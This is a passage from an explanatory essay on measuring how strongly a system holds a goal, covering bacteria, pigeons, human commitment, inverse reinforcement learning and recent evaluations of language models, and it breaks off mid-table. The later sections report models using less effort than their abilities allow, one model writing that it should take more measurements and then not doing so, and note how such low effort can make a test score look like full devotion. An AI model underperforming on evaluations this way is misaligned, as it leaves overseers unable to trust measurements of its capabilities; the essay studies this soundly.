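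Another difficulty is that a ball in a bowl rolls back to the bottom whenever someone pushes it, and faster if the bowl is steeper, yet hardly anyone would say that the ball wants to be there. Nagel excluded the ball from goal-directed systems because it has no internal parts that respond to changes in one another. If he was right, having a goal requires more than returning to the same state after a disturbance, although persistence might still measure the strength of a goal in systems that do have one.

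### Counting moves toward a goal

Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, leave aside the question of which systems have goals and propose a number for each of the two properties. To measure persistence, an observer first divides the space into regions where conditions are roughly the same. Within a region, the observer counts the system's moves, N, and the moves that bring it closer to the goal, G. Some of those would have happened by chance, so the observer also works out R, the share of moves toward the goal that a randomly moving system would make there. Persistence is then

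P = (G/N − R) / (1 − R).

The numerator is the system's improvement over chance, and the denominator is the largest improvement possible. P is therefore 0 for a system that moves at random and 1 for a system that always moves toward the goal. On an open line, R is one half, so P simplifies to 2G/N − 1.

R depends on boundaries and the rules of movement. On a grid where pieces move one step along the lines, a piece directly in line with its goal has only one good move out of four, so R is 0.25. In the corner farthest from the goal, every available move is good, so R is 1. P is then undefined because the system could not have done worse.

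Plasticity concerns the length of the whole path. The observer records many paths to the goal, groups them by starting distance and takes the median path length in each group. A straight line fitted to these medians has a slope S, and plasticity is

Q = 1/S.

A system that always heads straight for its goal travels exactly its starting distance, so both S and Q are 1. If each extra metre of starting distance adds four metres to the path, Q is 0.25.

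Lee and McShea first applied the measures to the gut bacterium *E. coli*, which swims straight, tumbles into a random new direction and swims again. It swims longer before tumbling when the concentration of an attractive chemical is rising. In data from another laboratory, bacteria swam in a narrow channel along which the concentration rose steadily. Lee and McShea checked every half second whether each bacterium had moved up or down the gradient. In one typical region, 13,748 of 26,303 moves (about 52 per cent) were upward, which gives a P of about 0.045.

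In the second demonstration, one person searched for a heat source hidden under a metal plate by moving a finger along the lines of a grid. The person made 40 searches, starting from the centre each time, and the source was moved to a new place for each search. When the finger was between one and two grid units from the source, 89 of 136 moves (65.4 per cent) were toward it. The average R was 0.379, so P was 0.275/0.621, or about 0.44.

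| | Persistence, P | Plasticity, Q |
|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* in a chemical gradient | About 0.04 in most regions | 0.714 and 0.502, for two finish lines |
| Person seeking a heat source | 0.08 to 0.47 at moderate distances | 0.176 |

The bacteria score lower on persistence and higher on plasticity. Lee and McShea take this as a sign that the two properties are partly independent, and that goal-directedness may be a composite, as some psychologists believe intelligence is.

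The contrast is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Suppose a system on a line takes steps of equal length, each independent of the last. Its average gain per step is its chance of a good move minus its chance of a bad one, which is P, so it needs d/P steps on average to cover a distance d. If the observer used average path lengths, the slope would be 1/P and Q would equal P. A P of 0.04 would then imply paths 25 times as long as the starting distance, far from what the bacteria's Q suggests.

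Part of the explanation is that bacteria swim in long straight runs, so one lucky run can cover a short distance. Another part is probably that Lee and McShea could calculate path lengths only for bacteria that reached the finish line while under observation. They acknowledge that this favours short paths, but see no reason why it should bias the slope. It could well bias the slope, because the farther a wandering bacterium has to go, the more likely it is to be missing from the data. That would make the line too flat and Q too high.

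The person's Q has a smaller, opposite problem. It can be too low because Lee and McShea counted path length in steps along the grid but measured starting distance in a straight line. A source eight units across and four up is 8.9 units away but takes 12 steps to reach, so even someone who went directly there would score only about 0.75.

### Wanting and sensing in one number

Lee and McShea decline to compare the person with the bacteria, so they do not conclude from the persistence scores that the person wanted to find the heat source more than the bacteria wanted the chemical. They liken goal-directedness to biological fitness, which depends on both the organism and its environment, and think that comparisons mean little when both differ greatly. For example, a person immersed in the bacteria's chemical gradient would be trying not to drown. A fair comparison would need two set-ups that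 matched in the ways relevant to each species, which Lee and McShea expect would be hard to design.

There is a further reason not to read P as strength, which applies even to a single species in a single set-up. Suppose a system on an open line devotes a share m of its moves to its goal and makes the rest at random. When it is pursuing the goal, it senses the right direction with probability a and moves accordingly. The share of moves toward the goal is then ma + (1 − m)/2, and putting this into the formula gives

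P = m(2a − 1).

| | Share of moves devoted to the goal, m | Chance of sensing the right direction, a | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devoted, with poor senses | 100% | 52% | 0.04 |
| Devoted, with better senses | 100% | 72% | 0.44 |
| Easily distracted, with perfect senses | 4% | 100% | 0.04 |

The first two systems pursue their goals equally strongly, but poorer sensing alone reduces P from 0.44 to 0.04. The first and third have the same P, although one does nothing but pursue its goal and the other barely pursues its goal at all. We can't tell from P alone which of these two *E. coli* resembles.

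Lee and McShea recognise that P depends on the senses. They imagine a blindfolded person looking for a pizza in a large field, who can smell it from up to ten metres away and has a persistence of zero beyond that. This is why they calculate P separately at each distance. Their data show the same effect. On average the person first felt the heat about four units from the source. P was between about 0.4 and 0.5 within that range and between about 0.1 and 0.26 at moderate distances outside it. Yet the person presumably wanted to find the source just as much when the finger was far from it.

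An observer could partly solve the problem by making the goal easier to sense, for example with a hotter source, until P stopped rising. In the model, a would then be close to 1 and P close to m. P would still not measure resistance to disturbance, because Lee and McShea treat a disturbance as anything that puts the system in a new place and say that its nature doesn't matter. A bacterium nudged off course by a faint current counts the same as one flung across the dish. P measures directional bias, much as the rate at which the drone corrected its error measured speed. To find out how hard a system is to divert, an observer has to vary the disturbance.

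### Behavioural momentum

Psychologists who study animal learning have done this since the 1970s. In a typical experiment, a hungry pigeon pecks a lit key, and the first peck after an unpredictable interval produces food. The key alternates between two colours every few minutes, and each colour signals a different average rate of food. Once the bird pecks steadily in both colours, the experimenters disrupt its pecking in the same way in each, for instance by feeding it before the session or stopping the food. They then compare its pecking rate in each colour with its rate in that colour before the disruption.

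Nevin and Grace (2000), in *Behavioral momentum and the Law of Effect*, compare the result to a moving object. The rate of pecking corresponds to velocity, and resistance to disruption corresponds to mass. Just as nobody can tell how much steel a concrete wall contains until they put a load on it, nobody can tell how resistant a behaviour is from watching it undisturbed. In its simplest form, the theory says that

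log(B/B₀) = −x/m,

where B₀ is the rate before the disruption, B the rate during it, x the size of the disruption and m the behaviour's "mass". The logarithm is there because equal disruptions should have equal proportional effects. If one dose of free food halves the rate, doubling the dose should reduce it to a quarter.

In a 1974 experiment by John Nevin, pigeons received food 60 times an hour in one colour and 20 times an hour in the other. The experimenters then gave them free food during the dark periods between colours. Pecking fell in both colours, but about one and a half times as steeply in the poorer one. Across many such experiments in Nevin's laboratory, the ratio of two masses was roughly the ratio of the food rates raised to the power 0.35. Four times as much food therefore gives about 1.6 times the mass, and a disruption that halves pecking in the poorer colour reduces it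 to about 65 per cent of its earlier rate in the richer one.

Nevin, Tota and colleagues (1990), in *Alternative reinforcement increases resistance to change*, showed that resistance doesn't just reflect how worthwhile pecking is. In their first experiment, pecking earned food on the same schedule in both colours, but in one colour the pigeons also got food whether they pecked or not. They pecked more slowly in that colour, as one would expect if the extra food makes pecking less worthwhile. But when the experimenters fed the birds beforehand or stopped all the food, pecking declined more slowly in that colour.

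The second experiment used two keys and three colours, and pecking the left key produced the extra food. *The Momentum of Compliance* (Nevin, 1996) describes how the three birds pecked the right key.

| Colour | Food per hour from right key | Food per hour from left key | Right-key pecking before disruption | Resistance of right-key pecking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 15 | 45 | Slowest | High |
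| Red | 15 | 0 | In between | Low |
| White | 60 | 0 | Fastest | High |

Pecking the right key earned the same amount of food in green as in red. The birds pecked it more slowly in green, but once the food stopped, their rate in red fell faster and ended up lower than in green. All three birds showed this pattern, whether the experimenters stopped the food, fed the birds beforehand or let them eat their fill in a long session. Resistance seemed to depend on the total food that a colour signalled, including food from a different key.

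Other researchers have found similar results in people. If the situation had included extra rewards unrelated to the task, adults with intellectual disabilities kept sorting objects for longer when someone turned on a television, and college students kept typing for longer when they had a puzzle book to hand. The psychologist F. Charles Mace reported a similar effect on an unwanted behaviour. A child who stole food did so less often after receiving rewards for eating properly, but when adults physically blocked the thefts, the child kept trying for far longer than before the rewards began. Clinicians are still working on this problem. In *Relative effects of four resurgence-mitigation strategies informed by behavioral momentum theory*, Mitteer, Fisher and colleagues (2026) examined whether measures such as sparser rewards for an alternative behaviour make severe destructive behaviour less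 likely to return after treatment.

### Whether resistance is wanting

These experiments separate how fast an animal responds from how well its responding resists disruption, which a count of attempts would combine. They show that a slower response can be harder to disrupt than a faster one. Some evidence also suggests that resistance reflects a single quantity. In 1997, Randolph Grace and Nevin let four pigeons choose which of two colours to work in, and separately measured how well their pecking in each colour resisted disruption. The birds preferred the colour in which food came sooner, and their pecking in it was also more resistant. When a bird's preference was stronger than the timing of food alone would predict, its resistance tended to be higher than predicted too, and the two deviations had a correlation of 0.52.

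That result gives some support to the view that choice and persistence have a common cause. However, the pigeons' preference was for a situation, while the persistence view requires a measure of how strongly a bird wants the food it is pecking for. The free food made the colour a better sign of food, but it presumably didn't make the pigeons want the earned food more.

A more serious problem is that some disruptions weaken the goal itself. Feeding a pigeon before a session makes it want food less. If it keeps pecking, its pecking probably no longer depends much on wanting food, perhaps because pecking at that colour has become a habit. Similarly, a dog that follows a scent through brambles shows that it wants the rabbit, but a dog that keeps following scents after eating three rabbits may only like following scents. Nevin and Grace call what they measure the strength of a response, which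 is more accurate than calling it the strength of a goal.

Researchers have also found limits to the theory itself, several of which Nevin reviews:

- David Harper and Anthony McLean varied how often food came in two colours, one of which gave larger portions. Pecking changed by the same proportion in both, although the larger portions had made pecking more resistant to free food between colours. They suggested that the theory may not hold for disruptions that alter the schedule itself.
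- Steven Cohen and colleagues required animals to respond either 40 or 160 times for each reward. When the animals worked under only one requirement for many sessions, resistance to feeding beforehand was the same for both. The expected difference appeared when the two requirements alternated within a session.
- Kennon Lattal equated the food in two colours but required slow pecking in one and fast pecking in the other. The slow pecking was more resistant.

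The effect of reward size on persistence is also uncertain. *Contrasting effects of reinforcer rate and magnitude on differential resistance to change* describes two experiments with people in which larger rewards affected neither the rate of responding nor its resistance to change, and notes that earlier results on reward size are mixed.

Cohen's finding matters most for goal strength because it suggests that resistance may depend on what an animal can compare its present situation with. Nevin had found something similar in pigeons. When he increased the food given during one colour and kept it constant during the other, pecking during the second colour became easier to disrupt.

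Even where the theory works, mass has no unit of its own. Nevin and Grace point out that mass is measured in units of shock if the disruption is an electric shock, and in units of food if it is feeding beforehand. They avoid the problem by applying the same disruption to two behaviours and taking the ratio of their masses. An observer can then say that one behaviour is, for example, 1.6 times as resistant to free food as another. The ratio, or even the order, might be different for another disruption.

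### Rewards that come only sometimes

Persistence and choice can rank rewards in opposite orders. Once rewards stop, animals that were rewarded for every response usually give up sooner than animals that were rewarded only some of the time. *Avian Emotions* calls this partial reinforcement extinction effect ubiquitous, and it occurs in many species. Yet when animals can choose, they respond more to a signal for certain reward than to a signal for occasional reward. If persistence after rewards stop measured how much animals wanted something, they would want the occasional reward more, contrary to their choices.

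A simple explanation is that the animals differ in how quickly they can discover that the food has stopped. After a single failure, an animal that has always received food for pressing a lever has good reason to conclude this. An animal that has received food for a quarter of its presses often sees several failures in a row. Suppose this second animal gives up once its run of failures would have had less than a 5 per cent chance under the old arrangement. Ten failures have a chance of 0.75¹⁰, or 5.6 per cent, and eleven have a chance of 4.2 per cent, so it will make eleven unrewarded presses. Different expectations can therefore make one animal persist longer than the other, even if both want the food equally and find pressing equally tiring.

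Animals need not reason about probabilities to show an effect like this. *Avian Emotions* gives a simpler account for trials that follow one another closely, when an animal still carries a trace of the last trial as the next begins. An animal rewarded only sometimes has learned to respond after both rewarded and unrewarded trials. One that was always rewarded has learned to respond only after a reward, so an unrewarded trial puts it in an unfamiliar situation. Birds also show the effect when trials are far apart, where fading traces are a less likely explanation.

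Nevin and Grace accept that the effect is a major exception to their rule. They try to accommodate it by dividing the disruption into two parts, the loss of the connection between response and food, and the change in the situation when food no longer appears. The second part is larger for an animal that was used to a lot of food. If r is the number of rewards per hour during training, the revised formula is

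log(B/B₀) = −x(c + dr)/rᵃ.

With c set to 1, the estimates from the 1990 experiment are 0.001 for d and 0.35 for a. Responding then declines at a speed of (c + dr)/rᵃ.

| Rewards per hour during training | Predicted speed of decline |
|---|---|
| 15 | 0.39 |
| 60 | 0.25 |
| 500 | 0.17 |
| 4,000 | 0.27 |

The last row is roughly what a pigeon gets when every peck produces food. The pigeon's responding falls faster than it would after 500 rewards an hour, as the effect requires, but more slowly than after 15. With these values, the model therefore predicts that occasional rewards produce greater persistence only if they are not too rare. Nevin and Grace say the data are a poor test because they fitted four parameters to nine measurements that covered only two rates of food.

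If, as the revision implies, the same mass can go with fast or slow extinction depending on how noticeable the change is, then the time an animal takes to give up doesn't measure mass by itself, whatever the right formula is. An observer would also have to know how different the new situation seems to the animal.

### Commitment

People also often persist with a goal because they have already chosen it. *The adaptive value of stubborn goals* (Holton, Niv and O'Reilly, 2025) gives the example of someone who stays in a queue while the next one moves faster. Models of human choice often include a separate term for this tendency, such as "stickiness" or "perseverance bias". Researchers usually treat the tendency as a nuisance they must remove to estimate values correctly.

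A simple model of this kind adds a stickiness term, κ, to the logit formula, so that the probability of staying with the current goal is

1 / (1 + exp(−(βd + κ))),

where β is the inverse temperature, as before, and d is the utility of the current goal minus that of the alternative. Suppose that a woman learning Spanish stays with it on 88 per cent of the occasions when she could switch to Italian, so that βd + κ is about 2. She may much prefer Spanish, or she may just be reluctant to switch. To find out, an observer needs cases in which she started with Italian. If she stays with Italian half the time, then −βd + κ is 0, and both βd and κ must be 1. Half of her apparent attachment to Spanish comes from its being the language she is already learning.

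Stickiness is therefore identifiable in this model if the observer can vary which goal comes first. The estimate is still in units of choice noise, and it assumes that stickiness is the same for both goals.

Caltech's *What Makes Us Persist Toward Long-Term Goals?* describes an experiment by Sneha Aenugu and John O'Doherty that compared people with computer players. In an online game, people collected cards in three suits and usually earned points for completing a set of seven. The odds of getting each suit changed from one block of play to the next. Suppose a player has five cat cards, but only one card in ten is now a cat and eight in ten are hats. The two missing cats will take 20 draws on average, while a whole set of hats will take about nine. Players tended to stay with a suit they had already started, even when switching was better.

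One explanation is that people prefer points soon and so favour sets that are nearly complete. To test this, Aenugu built one computer player that went by the current odds and another that also favoured nearly complete sets. People persisted more than either, so a preference for early rewards doesn't seem to fully explain their persistence. She suggests that they rely on a rough sense of momentum, which combines how far they have come with how fast they are progressing. This differs from momentum in Nevin's pigeon studies, which depends on resistance to disruption. People also switched more sensibly when they had better information about the odds, so their persistence partly reflected what they knew about the game.

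The players may have stuck with a suit because they had already invested effort in it, as people are known to do with things they have spent time or money on. But past investment can't explain the results of one study that Holton and colleagues discuss. Adults and children chose between two goals to pursue later, and learned what the goals would cost either before or after choosing. Those who had already chosen tended to keep the same goal once they knew the costs, though they had not yet spent anything on it.

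Whether this counts as wanting the goal more depends on how commitment works. Holton and colleagues distinguish between a "bonus" that makes the chosen goal more attractive and a filter that keeps people from noticing alternatives. If commitment adds a bonus, choosing a goal strengthens it. A child absorbed in building a tower of blocks, for example, seems to have acquired a real desire to finish it, even if she knocks it over right afterwards. If commitment works as a filter, someone who has decided to make lasagne and so walks past a take-away without noticing it may want lasagne no more than they did that morning.

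One experiment that Holton and colleagues review at least partly favours the filter. Participants made progress toward a goal while the values of that goal and its alternatives changed independently. As they progressed, they paid less attention to the alternatives, and the most committed people were the worst at reporting what the alternatives had looked like. But they continued to notice when their own goal lost value. A ten-point rise in an alternative and a ten-point fall in the current goal narrow the gap between them equally, but participants responded more to losses in their own goal, so how persistent they seemed depended on which value the experimenters changed.

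### One dog, three answers

The same is true of the dog on the scent. Suppose it has a poor nose and has found a rabbit on only one outing in five. It moves toward the rabbit barely more often than chance, so its P is low and its bias toward the goal is weak. If the rabbits disappear from the wood, it may keep searching for weeks because it is used to finding nothing, which makes it highly resistant to the loss of reward. But if a fresher trail crosses the old one, it may switch at once, with no reluctance.

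These results are consistent with each other, and a trainer could use each to predict something different. But none of them measures the strength of the dog's goal without further information. A low P could be due to the dog's sense of smell, its long search to what it has learned to expect, and its willingness to switch to how good the new trail smells. A defender of the persistence view could keep the dog's senses, expectations and alternatives fixed and measure only how much disturbance it takes to stop the dog. That would be a fairer test of how much the dog wants the rabbit, but it would also be very close to measuring an exchange rate, in this case how many brambles the dog will push through to get the rabbit.

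## Whether tests of AI systems can separate strength from cost and ability

Whether the dog's trainer should be disappointed depends on what strength is. If it is an exchange rate, a measured trade between brambles and rabbits fully captures it, and the cost belongs in the measurement. If it is a distance or a state inside the dog, cost and ability interfere with measuring it, and a good enough test should remove their effects. This is the first point on which the views really differ, because it determines what a better experiment could achieve.

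AI systems are a good place to look for a test that separates the strength of a goal from cost and ability. An experimenter can run the same model thousands of times from the same starting point, control everything around it and test its abilities one by one. Nobody can do this with an animal, so if behavioural tests can't separate the three in AI systems, they are unlikely to do so in animals.

### Any goal fits any behaviour

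Inverse reinforcement learning methods infer a system's goal from its behaviour. They represent the goal as a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation. They usually assume that the system pursues reward well, apart from random mistakes. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an observer can infer without that assumption. They describe a system as a reward function plus a planner, the procedure that turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the system's skill, biases and mistakes.

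Suppose a father loses every game of chess to his daughter. He may be a bad player who wants to win or a good player who wants to lose. In fact, any reward function can be paired with a planner that produces exactly his moves, since the planner could ignore the reward and always make those moves. Watching more games doesn't help, because this is true even for an observer who already knows what he would do in every position.

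A scientist would normally reply that some of these explanations are far-fetched and that we should prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that simplicity doesn't help either. They measure it by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and three odd explanations turn out to be very short:

- The father wants nothing, and his planner makes the same moves whatever he wants.
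- He gets a reward of 1 for each move he actually makes and 0 for any other, and he always takes the largest immediate reward.
- He gets a reward of −1 for each move he actually makes and 0 for any other, and he always takes the smallest immediate reward.

Each of these explanations is only slightly longer than a description of how the father plays. No explanation can be much shorter than that description, because running its planner on its reward function reproduces the description. The explanation most people would give, with a sensible goal and a believable set of human weaknesses, is longer. It also has an opposite of the same length, in which the reward's sign is flipped and the planner pursues the opposite of whatever reward it is given. Choosing the simplest explanation therefore doesn't show whether the father wants to win, let alone how much.

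The result depends partly on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this wouldn't happen in any reasonable language, but nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

Even so, people often agree about whether a father is letting his daughter win. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about one another that behaviour alone doesn't supply. A realist can add that someone who inspected a chess program's internals could check whether it searches for winning or losing moves. That would show the direction of the goal but not its strength, because the numbers inside a network have no natural unit. Anyone who measures strength from behaviour still has to assume something about the planner, and the question is how much each assumption lets them infer.

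### What a known inverse temperature buys

Researchers usually assume that the system tends to choose better actions, with some randomness. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe two common versions of this assumption. Both are forms of the logit formula, with long-run reward in place of utility. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out what an observer can learn from such behaviour if they know the inverse temperature β, where each action leads, and the discount factor γ, by which the system multiplies a reward for each step of delay.

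For example, a robot in a hall can go to the kitchen or the garden, and it chooses the kitchen 88 per cent of the time. If β is 1, the kitchen is worth 2 more to it in the long run. That advantage might come from going through the kitchen door or from what the robot finds on the other side. Let i be the kitchen's advantage in immediate reward and w its advantage in reward one step later, after which the episode ends. Then

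β(i + γw) = 2.

If γ is 0.5, the robot may care only about the door (i = 2, w = 0) or only about what is behind it (i = 0, w = 4). Cao and colleagues prove more generally that an observer can pick any long-run value for each situation and still find exactly one reward function that fits both those values and the behaviour. With n situations and k actions, the reward function contains nk numbers. The behaviour provides only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each situation must add up to 1, so one number per situation remains undetermined.

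Many methods fill this gap by implicitly treating the system as if it cared only about the next step. In the example, someone using these methods would conclude that the robot likes the door.

Watching the robot under a different discount factor gives a better answer. An experimenter can arrange this by changing the chance that an episode ends after each step, since a reward that may never come counts for less. Suppose that γ rises to 0.9 and the robot now chooses the kitchen 94 per cent of the time, which is an advantage of 2.8. The two equations are

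i + 0.5w = 2 and i + 0.9w = 2.8,

so w is 2 and i is 1. Changing where the actions lead works too. If γ is 0.5 but the kitchen door opens onto the garden half the time, the robot should choose that door about 82 per cent of the time. This gives i + 0.25w = 1.5, which has the same solution when combined with the first equation. The reward stays the same in each case, but the weight on the later part of it changes, so the observer can tell the parts apart. Cao and colleagues show that two discount factors, or two sufficiently different environments, are enough to recover the whole reward function up to a constant.

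Similar reasoning applies when one action can have several outcomes. If a robot can press a button that brings food half the time and nothing otherwise, its choice to press depends only on the average reward. A reward of 4 for food and 0 for nothing therefore fits its choices as well as a reward of 2 for each outcome. If the experimenter raises the chance of food to three quarters, the first average rises to 3 while the second stays at 2, and the robot's choices can then show which rewards fit better.

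Skalse and colleagues point out that this sort of ambiguity is harmless if every reward function that fits the data would serve the purpose equally well. These functions don't serve equally well when the purpose is to learn how strongly the robot wants something.

These results depend on knowing β. Without it, the two equations give only βi = 1 and βw = 2. Testing the robot in more environments doesn't help, because β multiplies the rewards in every equation. Since the constant is also free, the observer can determine the reward function only up to a positive affine transformation, as with utility in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. The observer can still tell that w is twice i, but only if β is the same in both tests. If the robot chooses more carefully when episodes last longer, the observer can't determine the ratio either.

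Researchers often set β to 1 by convention, and *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) shows that this convention can be understood in more than one way. Economists tend to explain noisy choices by temporary changes in utility that the observer can't see. Many machine-learning researchers instead assume that the system gets a bonus for acting unpredictably. Kang proves that, with matching conventions, the two models predict exactly the same behaviour. But when the robot goes to the garden, in the economists' model it wants the garden more at that moment, while in the other model it still prefers the kitchen as much as before and also values variety.

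Even a small mistake about the planner can distort the result. In the robot's case, an observer who thought the second discount factor was 0.7 instead of 0.9 would get a w of 4 and an i of 0, and would conclude that the robot doesn't care about the door. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that the standard models leave out much of what psychologists know about how people discount the future and respond to risk. They cite a 2021 study by Chan and colleagues, who found that wrong models can cause large errors in the inferred reward but that more accurate models reduce them.

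### How well a goal predicts behaviour

An observer who doesn't know β can instead choose the value that best fits the system's behaviour. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) use this idea to build a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness. It compares a prediction that assumes the system pursues a certain goal with a random guess. The measure follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it will do.

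Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a small grid, which sees a piece of cheese to its left or right and then moves left or right. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it −1. Suppose the mouse goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The observer looks for the β at which the logit formula best predicts the mouse's behaviour. This is about 0.69, at which the formula gives an 80 per cent probability that the mouse goes to the cheese. The logit formula is a natural choice because, for any given rate of success, it describes the most random behaviour that achieves that rate, and so assumes as little as possible about the mouse.

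The score is the average logarithm of the probability that the observer gave to what the mouse did, minus the same average for a coin toss:

0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

If a mouse always goes to the cheese, the best prediction gives that choice a probability of 1. The first part is then 0 and the score is 0.69, the highest possible for a single choice between two directions.

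Doubling the utilities to 2 and −2 changes neither score, because the best β is then half as large and the predictions stay the same. Fixing β in advance would make the score depend on the scale of the utilities. With β fixed at 1, doubling the utilities raises the average log-probability for the mouse that always goes to the cheese from −0.13 to −0.018. The mouse would look more goal-directed only because the observer chose larger numbers.

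| Trips toward the cheese | Best-fitting β | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Unlimited | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | −0.69 | 0.19 |
| 0% | Unlimited, but negative | 0.69 |

The mouse in the last row always avoids the cheese, yet it scores as high as one that always goes to it. The score measures how much a goal tells an observer about behaviour, and knowing where the cheese is helps equally to predict either mouse. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this and mention a simple fix, which is to give a negative sign to any system that does worse than chance, but they leave it out for simplicity.

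Even with the sign corrected, the score wouldn't measure strength. A mouse that barely likes cheese but has nothing else to do will go to it every time and score 0.69, the same as a starving mouse. The score can also be higher when there is more to predict, so ten such choices in a row could score 6.9. The score is always zero for an outcome the system can't affect, as it would be for Marty's wish about the hurricane.

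The measure separates strength from ability better than it separates strength from cost. Suppose that another mouse can't see the cheese and relies on its nose, which is right 80 per cent of the time. It always follows its nose, so it reaches the cheese on 80 per cent of trips. An observer who assumes that the mouse knows where the cheese is will give it a score of 0.19. An observer who assumes that it responds to the smell will give it 0.69, because on every trip it does the best thing given what it smells. Lee and McShea's persistence score can't be used to distinguish poor senses from half-hearted pursuit. The improvement depends on the observer finding out separately how accurate the mouse's nose is.

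### Five attempts with a known chance of success

In the model of repeated attempts, the system made five attempts, so pV/c is above 5 and at most 6. If tests of its ability have shown that p is 0.1, then V/c is above 50 and at most 60. The observer can narrow this range by making the task easier or harder and counting the attempts again.

| Chance of success, p | Cost of the nth attempt | Attempts | Range for V/c |
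|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | nc | 5 | 50 to 60 |
| 0.2 | nc | 10 | 50 to 55 |
| 0.11 | nc | 6 | 54.5 to 63.6 |
| 0.1 | 2nc | 2 | 40 to 60 |

Together, these counts put V/c between 54.5 and 55. Someone who thinks that strength is an exchange rate can regard this as a complete success, since measuring ability has turned an uninformative count into a precise rate. But varying p or c can't determine V itself, because multiplying V and c by the same number would leave every count in the table unchanged.

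An observer can separate the relative strength of two goals from both ability and cost, as long as an attempt at either goal costs the system the same. Suppose the system makes ten attempts at a second goal, again with a p of 0.1 and the same costs. The value of that goal is between 100 and 110 times c, so it is between about 1.7 and 2.2 times the value of the first goal, whatever c is.

### Using abilities to the full

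Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, set out to correct for ability in this way. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and abilities to achieve a given goal, and they calculate it as

(actual result − random result) / (result its abilities allow − random result).

A model that makes full use of its abilities scores 1, even if those abilities are poor. A model that performs at chance scores 0, and one that does worse scores below 0. A score above 1 would mean that the experimenters had underestimated the model's abilities.

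The models worked in a simulated world of three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. One task was to build the highest possible tower from two blocks. The models could measure a block as often as they liked, but each reading had a random error, typically about 10 per cent. In a separate test, a model only had to report the height of one block. Everitt and colleagues then ran 10,000 simulations to estimate how high the model's towers would be if it chose blocks using height estimates with the same errors it had made in that test.

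With four blocks, a random pair averages 15 centimetres and the best pair 17. Suppose a model's errors in the separate test imply towers of 16.8 centimetres, but its towers average only 16.2. Its score is 1.2/1.8, or about 0.67. A less able model whose errors imply 16.2 centimetres would score 1 for building the same towers.

In the other tasks, the models had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. Sometimes they only had to name the best division, and sometimes they also had to build it. During building, each action had a 20 per cent chance of turning into a random one, and each update had a 20 per cent chance of including a distracting passage from Wikipedia. The last task combined all of this with measuring.

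Everitt and colleagues ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, 30 times for each task and number of blocks. Most models didn't make full use of their abilities, especially when they had to measure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full use. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take multiple measurements, and continued without taking them.

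The scores differed from task performance. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building an arrangement that someone else had specified, but no better than the other models at planning and building one themselves, so they scored lower. The models ranked in roughly the same order in all four tasks, which suggests that the scores reflect something stable about each model. Conversation length doesn't seem to be the main explanation for the scores, although long conversations can make language models perform worse. When Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation, the models generally did better than on the full task.

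The weak point is the measurement of ability. A model's typical error is 10 per cent if it measures a block once, 5 per cent if it averages four readings and 1 per cent if it averages 100. If it stops after four readings in the separate test, 5 per cent appears to be the best it can do, although it could have reached 1 per cent. If it also stops after four readings in the tower task, it gets full marks. A model that made equally little effort in both would therefore appear fully devoted to its goal.

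Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that they have to assume small tasks demand less goal-directedness than large ones. They use the number of readings in the separate test as another measure of goal-directedness, and it ranks the models in much the same order. This agreement supports the ranking, but it means that the models differed in effort on a test meant to measure only ability.

It is also unclear what the models saved by measuring less, since Everitt and colleagues neither limited nor penalized measurements. They suggest that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short and finish tasks promptly, and compare this to an animal conserving energy. A low score could then mean that a model's goal of building the tower is weak or that its goal of being brief is strong. The score corrects imperfectly for ability, but it still reflects V/c, and nobody has measured c.

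Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when Everitt and colleagues told it to "really go for it", and worse ones, especially with five blocks, when they told it "your answer doesn't matter, so why bother". Even with encouragement, it performed well below what its abilities allowed. The prompts may have changed the strength of the model's goal of building a high tower. But a model whose goal is to give people what they ask for should also do less work after being told that the answer doesn't matter, even if that goal is just as strong as before.

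*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) starts from the same concern about ability. It describes an agent that first took standard tests of its abilities and then faced altered versions of its environment. The agent coped well with changes that kept the task equally difficult, but harder tasks and irrelevant cues that looked like goals affected its behaviour. Keeping the difficulty constant is useful because it makes a lack of ability less likely to explain a change in behaviour.

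The experimenters also used probes, which are simple programs trained to read information from a network's internal activity. A probe can show that an agent carries information about its goal, but not how strongly the agent holds that goal, because an engineer can rescale the activity without changing what the agent does.

### Making a model pay

None of these tests required a model to give up anything in particular. Tagliabue and Dung (2025) did require this in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, using a method they adapted from animal studies, including Elwood and Appel's work on hermit crabs. They wanted to know whether preferences could measure welfare in AI systems, if such systems have any.

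The researchers first asked three Claude models what they would like to talk about, 100 times with each of three prompts. Each model then explored a virtual building with four rooms, each containing 20 letters that it could read and answer. One room held letters about the model's favourite topics, and the others held coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism of the model. The model could explore freely in some sessions, but in others it learned after four letters that entering a room would now cost or earn it coins.

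| Room | Price of entry | Reward for entry |
|---|---|---|
| Favourite topics | 20 coins | 2 coins |
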